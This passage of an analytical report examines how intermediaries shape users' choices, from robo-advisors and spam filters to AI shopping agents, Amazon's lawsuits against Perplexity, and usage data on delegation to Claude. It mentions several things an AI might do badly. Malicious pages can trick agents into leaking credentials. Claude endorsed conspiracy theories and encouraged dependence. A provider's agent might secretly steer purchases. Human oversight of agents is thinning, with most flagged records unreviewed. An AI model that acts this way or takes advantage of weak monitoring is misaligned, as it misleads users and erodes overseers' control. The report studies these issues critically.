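Charles Schwab's robo-advisor, which Gamba and colleagues leave out, is better evidence of a default that favoured the provider. From March 2015 to November 2018, it kept between 6 and 29.4 percent of customers' money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab earned revenue from this cash. Its own analyses showed that customers would make less money this way under most market conditions, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Schwab's defence,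 quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022), was that customers avoided an advisory fee in return.

Schwab agreed to pay customers $187 million, so a regulator with legal powers can win compensation for users. But the settlement came more than three years after the period it covered, and it concerned what Schwab had failed to disclose. In 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal to extend its conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms themselves, after the industry opposed it.

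### Recommenders: nothing independent from the start

Recommender systems never had open rules. They run on the platform's servers, learn from records only the platform holds and are optimized for a goal the platform chooses. YouTube, for example, switched its goal from clicks to watch time. Volunteers could write EasyList because anyone can see which address an ad comes from, but nobody outside the company can see which videos a recommender filtered out. A browser extension can hide or reorder the videos on the page, but it can't restore the ones that were filtered out.

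Viewers, like most creators, therefore never had any control over the ranking to lose.

### Better service, fewer ways to object

The study's main finding is that a service can improve for each user while people's collective ability to contest its rules declines. Gamba and colleagues identify three conditions that helped preserve this ability. People outside the company need a way to observe the relevant facts without its help, infrastructure it doesn't control where they can use that knowledge, and a formal way to challenge decisions.

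| Tool | Publicly observable information | Independent infrastructure | Formal route of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Yes, anyone can see where ads come from | Intact on Firefox, reduced on Chrome | Open for volunteers' lists, closed to users for the coalition's standards |
| Spam filters | Lost when filtering came to depend on private data | Still exists, but isn't enough without that data | Open for the early blocklists, closed at M3AAWG |
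| Robo-advisors | Partly, because of regulation | None | Yes, through regulators |
| Recommenders | None | None | None at first, and EU rules have changed little so far |

The evidence is strongest for independent infrastructure. uBlock Origin can use the same public lists in either browser but keeps its full capabilities only on Firefox, so the browser must account for the difference. The evidence for a formal way to challenge the rules is weaker, because this condition is almost the same as the outcome it is supposed to explain. If good governance means that people can contest the rules, we should expect contestation to survive where governance is good.

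Only spam filtering clearly shows service improving while contestation declines. Chrome's built-in ad filter is a milder example. Recommenders had no contestation to begin with, and regulation opened up some of what robo-advisors do. Gamba and colleagues don't claim that users must give up contestation to get better service, and they leave open whether cleaner inboxes required closed rules.

### How disputed choices escape regulation

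When regulators force a company to make one decision openly, the company may be able to make much the same decision somewhere else. Gamba and colleagues call this nested re-embedding. Suppose a regulator requires a robo-advisor to publish its formula for sorting customers into risk categories. The company could comply and still leave customers no better off by wording the questions it asks them so that most land in the category whose funds earn it the most.

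The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to document their recommenders' ranking criteria and offer at least one option that doesn't use behavioural profiling. Auditors have found large gaps between these documents and what the recommenders appear to do. In American lawsuits over social media's harm to minors, a court let claims about parental controls and session limits proceed but dismissed claims that would have required platforms to change their ranking.

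These examples show that companies kept discretion over important details, but not that they moved decisions into those details in response to regulation. One of the two robo-advisor audits the study relies on appeared in 2018, the year the study gives for MiFID II's arrival, so that audit could hardly show firms adapting to the rules. Comparing the same firms' questionnaires before and after the rules took effect would be a much better test.

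### Security and better technology as rival explanations

Google says it introduced Manifest V3 to protect users. Cronin (2019) explains in *Improving Security and Privacy for Extensions Users* that, under the old system, Chrome passed an extension everything in a network request, which could include emails or photos. Google was blocking about 1,800 malicious uploads to its extension store a month but said its reviewers couldn't catch every one. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) adds that the new rules ban code fetched from remote servers and make it harder for malware to keep running.

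These benefits are real, and a company that sold no advertising might have made the same change. But browser makers had a choice, since Firefox kept the old interface available. Whether there was a good reason for the change is also a separate question from who should have made the decision.

Better technology explains much more of what happened with spam. *Searching Personal Collections* (2024) describes a comparison from 2000 in which a classifier far outperformed a hand-made list of banned words. Such lists are cruder than blocklists of senders, so this isn't a direct comparison with the volunteers' work. Ferrara suspects that companies hide how their filters work partly to stay ahead of competitors and partly because spammers would exploit the details. A charity running a spam filter would also have to hide those details from spammers.

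Gamba and colleagues accept that such explanations may account for particular moments, but argue that none explains the pattern across all four histories. That is true, but the pattern may have several causes. They also chose the cases partly for how they had developed, and drew them from the United States and Europe. This is a sensible way to find a possible pattern, but it can't show how common the pattern is.

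### A good filter or a say in how it works

Many people would gladly give up any say over spam rules for a clean inbox, and they may be right to. Challenging rules takes time, and spammers would use an appeals process too. Gamba and colleagues concede that giving users more power can be dangerous, and that one user's power can come at another's expense.

However, a filter's mistakes also harm people who didn't choose it. Someone who gets too much junk mail can switch email companies, but the choir can't choose a different filter for its audience. Preferring quality to a vote also makes sense only if people can tell when quality has fallen, and they will notice junk in their inbox much sooner than too much cash in their portfolio.

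Gamba and colleagues say they would have to revise their account if people readily regained the ability to contest a tool after losing it in several areas at once, such as infrastructure and knowledge. Sustained contestation without the conditions they identify would also count against the account. "Readily" and "sustained" are vague, so a fair test would need to set the number of years in advance and have someone else choose the cases.

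The negotiations over Manifest V3 are almost a counterexample, because developers won changes to Google's infrastructure even though they had no formal power to demand them. But AdGuard had its own data on how people used filter lists, and the makers of Firefox and Safari took part in the same discussions, so the developers weren't relying on Google alone.

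## AI agents as the next intermediaries: whether they weaken or repeat platform dependence

Google could weaken ad blockers because it owned the browser they ran in. An AI agent that shops for someone is vulnerable in a similar way, because it needs access to the shop's website and the shop may not want it there. But the company that supplies the agent also gains a position rather like Google's, because it decides much of what the user sees and buys. Agents could therefore make people less dependent on today's platforms, or they could make people dependent on the companies that supply the agents.

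### What agents do and who supplies them

Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, is a good example of a current consumer agent. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. It works through its own browser on a computer in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. Users can instruct it through WhatsApp, and most of what it does is free.

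*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) lists web agents or agent browsers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity, Microsoft and Amazon. These are platform agents, meaning agents controlled by a company whose interests may differ from the user's. Meta brings the number of suppliers to seven, and four of them (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) already ran large platforms before they offered an agent.

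Businesses use agents to do office work, such as filling out spreadsheets, and to connect software that was never designed to work together. An agent can read the documentation of two systems and write the code that passes data between them. Marro and Torr expect this to help charities and local councils, which often have old software and few technical staff.

When Muse came out, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) described agents as popular with programmers but not yet widely used by anyone else. Nobody has long-term data on people who let agents shop for them, so both sides of the argument about lock-in rely heavily on how the products are built and what happened with earlier platforms.

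### Where a provider can steer

Suppose the piano tuner asks her agent to buy a dehumidifier for under $200. Forty online shops sell suitable models, and the agent looks at eight of them. Two block it. It ranks the models from the other six by its own measure of value and keeps the top four, then drops one because its memory includes her complaint about a noisy fan last spring. She tells it to go ahead, and it buys the first of the remaining three with its default wallet and delivery option.

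She gets a decent machine for $170. A better one was on sale for $140 in a shop that the agent never visited.

This could happen without anyone cheating, because an agent has to stop searching at some point. But the provider could also favour a partner or itself at each of these steps. Meta promises users a complete log of what Muse has done and plans to do, and Muse asks for approval before it buys anything. The log would show the tuner which shops Muse visited, but not the $140 machine. Meta also promises not to share people's conversations with its advertising systems, which protects their data but doesn't determine how Muse chooses between shops. Users would have trouble telling if Muse favoured a shop for Meta's benefit, though it may never do so.

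Defaults are easier to observe. Amazon shoppers used to have to click an icon to consult the company's AI assistant, Rufus. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which answers queries typed into the ordinary search bar. Shoppers who had never chosen to ask an AI for suggestions began getting them.

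### Why agents could loosen platforms' hold

Marro and Torr think agents will make lock-in much harder to maintain. They say online services stay closed to each other because connections are expensive to build, large platforms profit from withholding them, and terms of service often forbid automated access.

Agents are most convincing as a way to reduce the expense of connecting services. Suppose ten services each store data in their own format. Linking every pair takes 45 connectors, which would cost $900,000 at $20,000 each. If one service then changed its format, nine connectors would break. An agent that understands two services' formats can write a connector between them when somebody needs it.

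If a platform refuses to offer a connection, an agent can use the website as a person would, by reading the page and clicking. Agents have improved at this quickly. On WebArena, a benchmark that tests agents on tasks in working copies of websites, the best score rose from about 9 percent in March 2023 to 71.6 percent in January 2026, compared with about 78 percent for people. Marro and Torr conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a computer that a person can, so platforms gain little by closing themselves off.

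WebArena doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Its websites have no defenses against agents, whereas some companies employ engineers and lawyers to keep agents off their sites. Marro and Torr do acknowledge that platforms have begun to defend themselves and that the law is unclear.

Where agents can access services, they make it easier to use several at once. The cook who posts on YouTube and TikTok and also writes to a mailing list could have an agent reformat each recipe for all three. Agents could also weaken network effects. If the tuner's friends all use a messaging app that she dislikes, her agent could read their messages and post her replies, so she would rarely need to open it. An agent still couldn't give the cook the subscriber list that YouTube withholds.

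An agent that applies the user's own ranking is a greater threat to platforms that sell advertising. It can read every search result and sort them all by price per litre, whether or not they are advertisements. If half of Amazon's shoppers used such agents, a seller's advertisements would reach only half as many people. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects companies like Amazon to resist these agents because the companies sell shoppers' attention to advertisers and use it to suggest extra purchases.

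*Some Simple Economics of AGI* both supports this case and gives a reason to doubt it. Its main argument is that AI makes tasks very cheap to carry out, but checking the results still takes scarce human time. An agent will be able to compare forty offers at almost no cost, but a person will still have to spend time checking that it compared them fairly.

If an agent saves the tuner $8 on her monthly household shopping, and checking its choices would take her half an hour, she won't check. If the provider then steered her to a partner shop and reduced the saving to $5, she would still be better off than without the agent and would have no reason to suspect anything. The paper expects the winning companies to be those that can vouch for results, and network effects to form around trusted outcomes. That would protect users from bad agents, but it could also make it hard for a new agent with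 no track record to win them over.

### Why agents could become the new gatekeepers

The features that make Muse convenient would also make it a nuisance to leave. It remembers details that a user mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions. It stores logins and can use them without seeing them. It pays through Link, a digital wallet built by Stripe, which gives it a one-time card number to protect the real one. Link's purchase protections, which include cover for price drops and free returns, also apply to Muse's purchases, so a user who moved to an agent outside that scheme would lose them.

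Reconnecting fifteen services to a new agent at ten minutes each would take two and a half hours, about as long as changing banks. Rebuilding the old agent's memory would take far longer, and most people couldn't list what it held.

Muse also makes suggestions unprompted. In Meta's example, it turns a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list. The suggestion starts with something saved on one Meta product and ends in a purchase through another. An agent like this could extend an existing platform's reach, even though people had hoped it would free them from platforms.

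Shops may have more to lose than users, because a popular agent could become their main point of contact with customers. Suppose a shop makes $12,000 a month before any commission, and 60 percent of its sales come through one agent. The agent's owner asks for a commission that would cost the shop $3,000. If the shop pays, it keeps $9,000. If it refuses, it keeps the $4,800 from its direct customers plus whatever it earns from the agent's customers who come to it anyway. Refusing leaves the shop better off only if more than about 58 percent of those customers do so. Otherwise it will pay the commission and complain, as Amazon's sellers do now.

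The figures are invented, and no shop is known to be in this position. So far, researchers have mostly used simulated markets to study how agents treat sellers. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, considers it an open question how money will move between agents and retailers, and whether shoppers want agents at all.

Both cases can be right, because agents make it easier to switch shops but may make it harder to switch agents. Marro and Torr themselves warn of new lock-in around particular agent frameworks. For the tuner, the result depends on whether she can take her agent's memory and permissions to another agent. If she can, she can change both shops and agents more easily, but otherwise she will depend on one agent instead of several shops.

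### Amazon's fight to keep agents out

All of this assumes that agents can access the platforms. Amazon began blocking several AI companies' automated programs in 2025, and that November Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had also blocked the one ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. The retail consultant Scot Wingo told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be the internet's "front door" rather than its back end.

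The same month, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was doing the shopping, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Perplexity argues that an agent inherits the permissions of the person it works for, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Amazon says agents must identify themselves and accept a shop's decision to refuse them.

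Amazon had a strong precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that logged in to Facebook with its users' permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform could revoke such a company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

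The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). The browser runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon directly. Federal hacking law punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that an assistant is a tool, not a person. It was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason.

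Civil-liberties groups, including the ACLU, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of these laws, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The judges also said that barring Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" in a filing covered by Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

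The ruling was a limited victory for agents. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws, and sent the case back to the district court. Amazon can still set terms for its own site, and it soon changed tactics. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. If the judges misunderstood how Comet works, their reasoning may not hold up.

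By then Amazon had also blocked Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions, "to which our customers have agreed". The August ruling could therefore create a problem for users. If the shopper is the one accessing Amazon, she may also be the one breaking its terms, and Amazon can close her account much more easily than it can defeat Meta in court.

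Muse might do worse than Comet under the hacking laws too. It runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computer contacts Amazon rather than the shopper's own. That is closer to what Power Ventures did. No court has ruled on this point, but the law could favour agents that run on people's own devices.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's consent to take orders for it. The comparison fits an agent that serves millions of people from a rival's servers, but it fits the tuner's case less well. She already has an Amazon account, and using an agent is more like sending a friend out with a shopping list. It would seem odd for a shop to require that friend to identify himself.

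Still, some of Amazon's objections would be reasonable even from a shop with no assistant of its own. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company cites security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' logins. Meta doesn't deny storing them, and says Muse can use them without seeing them. Marro and Torr accept that malicious web pages can trick agents into revealing credentials or doing things nobody asked for. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, but this is much less persuasive, because many shoppers would want an agent for that reason.

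TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well. But Shopify, which supplies software to independent online shops, welcomed Muse, and Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) found retailers still divided in November. An independent shop that struggles to attract customers has good reason to let agents in, while a marketplace with plenty of customers can turn them away. So agents are getting in most easily where there was least lock-in for them to remove. This is the best evidence so far against Marro and Torr's claim that agents make openness "effectively unavoidable", although a legal right to use an agent could change this pattern.

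### Who governs the connections between agents and services

An agent doesn't need to click through a website if the service offers it an official connection, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to make one. In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP over to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects.

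At its launch the foundation had eight top-tier members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies in that tier get seats on the governing board, which controls the budget and approves new projects. Maintainers, not the board, write the standard. They serve as individuals, though several work for the companies involved. Anyone may propose a change, but a maintainer has to sponsor it.

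People who use agents have no reserved seat, and neither do the small shops and local newspapers whose sites agents visit. They can read the specification and join the public discussion, which is more than the industry group behind email delivery standards allows. But they can't vote and have nowhere to appeal if a change harms them.

Seats would be of limited help to them, because MCP covers little of what they would want to influence. It specifies how an agent communicates with a service once the two are connected. The agent's provider still decides which services appear in its directory and which one the agent picks when several could do the job. Membership also doesn't oblige a company to admit other companies' agents. Amazon's cloud division helped launch the foundation, but Amazon's store blocks those agents.

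A shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes agents easier to replace. A hotel that builds one MCP connection can accept bookings from any agent that supports MCP, so a new agent doesn't have to persuade every hotel to build another connection.

### What AI answers have done to publishers

News publishers have dealt with an AI intermediary for longer than shops have. Google now answers many searches with an AI-written summary above the links, and readers who find what they need there may never visit the sites that supplied the information.

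The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary and on 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. The summaries probably didn't cause the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle, and people might have clicked less on those anyway.

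Broader data from the analytics company Chartbeat, published by the Reuters Institute in January 2026, show that Google searches sent about a third fewer visits to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, and 38 percent fewer in the United States. These figures include declines from any cause, such as readers losing interest in the news. Google said in August 2025 that the total clicks it sends to websites had stayed fairly stable. Both could be true if people now click more on forums and videos and less on news.

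Losing visits from Google is serious for a publisher, but blocking Google would be worse. For example, a site with 900,000 visits a month, 600,000 of them from Google, would lose 200,000 visits, or 22 percent of its total, if its Google traffic fell by a third. If it blocked Google altogether, it would lose two thirds of its visits. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work in AI answers without fair payment, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in search.

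Publishers let Google copy their pages into its index because the index sent them readers. Google later used the copies to produce summaries, which was a much less attractive arrangement for publishers. Readers sensibly accepted the summaries to save time, and publishers lost visits through a choice they had no part in.

### Agents and earlier platforms compared

| | Earlier platforms | AI agents in late 2026 |
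|---|---|---|
| Speed | Creators accepted separate offers over many years | Muse combined email, shopping, payments and memory at launch, but most people don't yet use agents |
| Breadth of tasks | Mostly one activity, such as video or shopping | Potentially anything a person can do on a website |
| Switching cost | Followers, reviews and sales history | Memory, permissions and payment links |
| Visibility of the intermediary's choices | Shoppers can scroll through the results, but creators can't see how the ranking works | A log can show what the agent did, but not what it never considered |
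| Ability to act | Ranks, recommends and sets rules | Can also spend money, send messages and negotiate |

The first two rows suggest that people could come to depend on agents faster than they did on platforms, and in more parts of their lives. A creator who lost her YouTube income still had her email and her bank, but someone who runs all three through one agent could have trouble with all of them at once.

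An agent should, however, be easier to leave than YouTube, provided that its company lets people export what it has stored. A YouTube creator can't take her audience elsewhere because 200,000 other people would have to move too. The tuner's agent works just as well for her if none of her friends has one, and its memory of her is only data. Agents could become harder to leave if they begin to deal mainly with other agents from the same company, or if shops offer their best prices only through one company's agent.

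Agents also depend on platforms owned by other companies, which can shut them out, as Amazon shut Muse out of its shop in an evening. YouTube hosted its videos itself, so no outside company could cut off its access to them. As long as large platforms can block agents, an agent's provider will have a weaker hold on its users than YouTube has on creators, and the agent will be less useful to them.

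Users can give an agent instructions, at least in principle including instructions to help them leave, whereas creators could never instruct YouTube's ranking software. The agent could write down everything it remembers about the user, list the services it can log in to and set up its own replacement. Any Muse user could test now whether it would do all that for someone moving to a competitor.

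## Records of use: how much people and companies hand to AI

Few people let an AI agent shop for them yet, but millions ask chatbots for advice, and many programmers do other things while agents write code for them. The companies that run these systems keep logs of how they are used.

A log of the piano tuner's activity might show that she asks for more drafts each month, which means she uses the assistant more, or that she has stopped editing them, which suggests she relies on it more. But the log could look the same whether or not she could still run her bookings without the assistant, so it wouldn't show whether control had passed to it.

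### Handing over personal decisions

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

To protect users' privacy, Claude did nearly all the reading. A small version first filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger version rated the rest for three kinds of distortion, each as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a person's. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" from Claude counts as close to a "severe" from a person.

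In the table, the severe rates for value judgements and actions come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
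| Actions | The user lets Claude make many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

"Potential" means a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions, whether or not it did. Sharma and colleagues compare it to seeing a doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so there is potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses that position.

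The researchers counted a distortion as actual only if the conversation itself showed a sign of it. Some users later said they had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it at once, with remarks like "it wasn't me". Others cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Because the researchers looked for such signs in moderate cases as well as severe ones, actual distortion of actions can be slightly more common than severe potential for it.

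Sharma and colleagues think the true rates of actual distortion are probably higher, because people who regret something may never tell Claude, and people who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false. But false alarms can also inflate the measured rates. If something is detected once in 6,000 conversations, one false alarm in every 12,000 would account for half the cases. The researchers did find some false alarms. Their search for users who treated Claude as their master also returned users who had told Claude to call them master.

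About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5 percent on health and less than 1 percent on software, which made up about 40 percent of all use. The rates were higher among users who were in distress or depended heavily on Claude. The Biggish puts severe dependence, where someone says they can't get through the day without the AI, at about 1 in 2,500 conversations. These figures don't show that Claude caused the dependence. Some users may have turned to Claude because they had nobody else, since in about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user had no other working source of support.

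Distortion of actions is the kind closest to delegation. In a typical case, someone asks Claude what to write to a romantic interest, sends the answer nearly word for word, and returns for the next one, sometimes more than a hundred times. Claude may also tell them to wait three or four hours before replying. The rate of 1 in 6,000 covers only severe cases. With moderate cases, which are far more common, the total was 13,172 conversations, or nearly 1 percent of the sample, compared with 7,200 for distortion of beliefs.

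The measured rate of delegation depends heavily on how delegation is defined. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study its logs. One of them, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that over half of conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Asking for help with a tenancy dispute would qualify, even if the user rewrote every line Claude wrote. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude produced. People therefore often use Claude for consequential tasks but seldom hand over the decision altogether.

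### What people rate highly

Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did interactions in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share fell well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that the user had made judgements or taken actions that weren't really their own.

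In Oberman's model, an adviser encourages users to rely on it because reliant users approve of it more. The ratings fit that assumption on every topic. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and the researchers couldn't see how the same user would have rated a less accommodating answer, so users may simply have liked being agreed with.

It also isn't clear that such ratings shape the finished assistant. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed how often disempowering answers appeared. Users seemed to prefer such answers and the preference model didn't favor them, but training Claude on its scores wouldn't have eliminated them either.

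### The rise after May 2025

The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10 percent. The rise was sharpest after May 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the increase took several months, so the new models can't easily explain all of it.

The people who give ratings may have changed instead. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. In 600 they complain that Claude got something wrong, and 20 of the other 400 have potential for distortion, which is 2 percent of the total. If a better model halves the complaints, users rate only 700 conversations, and the same 20 make up nearly 3 percent. The share has risen by almost half, although nobody has handed over more decisions.

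Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't be the whole explanation. But a better model would attract fewer complaints about its relationship advice too. Users may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. A sample of unrated conversations from each month would give a much better answer, but Anthropic keeps most of those only for a limited time.

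### Programmers who stop approving every step

Programmers have moved further than most people from asking AI for drafts to letting an agent act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how they use Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval.

People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Yet the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between instructions.

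Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, they have kept their control but exercise it differently. This is plausible, especially as people most often interrupted to give Claude technical information it lacked or to correct it.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean more checking. Suppose that over 100 turns, a new user approves 300 separate actions and interrupts five times, while an experienced user approves none individually and interrupts nine times. The experienced user may have watched the other 91 turns closely or not at all. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrust the agent may also tend to give up before reaching 750 sessions, which would shift the average towards automatic approval even if no individual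 changed their habits.

Data on use inside Anthropic provide better evidence that people stepped in less because less went wrong. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 and Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, though Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

People also oversee agents less as tasks get more complex. On the service other companies use to build products with Claude, people were involved in 87 percent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic says these figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually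 test the result and undo a mistake.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that by August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission. The company took this as a sign that approval had become a habit, and made an automatic mode the default on several of its plans. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a similar concern that month from Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people may pay less attention when an agent keeps asking for approval.

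Careful users would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless, so the approval rate is weak evidence of how closely people were looking. Anthropic says automatic mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, so users may not have lost any safety. But the new default makes later records harder to interpret, because people who use automatic approval may never have opened the settings, whereas before the change they had to choose it.

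### Companies that delegate their own research

AI developers have published some of the most detailed figures on how an organisation, usually their own, hands work to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised.

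IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal messages and documents in July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of the work AI did. Claude at least collaborated with staff on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of the work entirely on its own.

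Outsiders have had trouble checking how much difference this makes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, got unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

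The rise to 26 percent is strong evidence that staff are using Claude more and moving from doing the work to supervising it. How much they rely on Claude depends on how well they supervise. According to IT之家, an automatic system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of the most urgent. Staff also watch their own agents directly, but reading every flagged record, at ten minutes each, would take more than 400 full-time employees. Anthropic would find it much easier to use fewer agents than to go back to checking them by hand.

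In an earlier survey, most of Anthropic's employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work. Many engineers said they started with simple tasks and gradually trusted Claude with more complex ones, the same pattern as the tuner and her emails. They preferred to hand over tasks that were boring or whose results they could check quickly. This is sensible, and it helps them keep control as long as they keep choosing tasks they can check.

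OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. In October, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of new models but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished ones.

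These figures mainly measure ability. They could rise because agents improve or because researchers learn which tasks to give them, and they don't show whether anyone relies on the results without checking. A September report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has more evidence on control. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. But very little of what they produced was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed someone to step in at least once.

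One detail in that report comes closer to a transfer of control than any of the percentages. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A researcher who would rather ask a person now has one fewer place to go, even if she never uses an agent herself. OpenAI could restart the sessions now, because the team still works there and is improving its systems instead. Restarting them in five years would be much harder if the people who knew the answers had left.

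Other companies have published less. EconoTimes describes an April 2026 report by an MIT working group on generative AI, which studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. Workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The working group found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required. This is evidence that the companies used AI more and divided labour differently. To tell whether control also moved, one would need to know whether the companies kept people who could still run the processes by hand, and how hard it would be to change AI suppliers.

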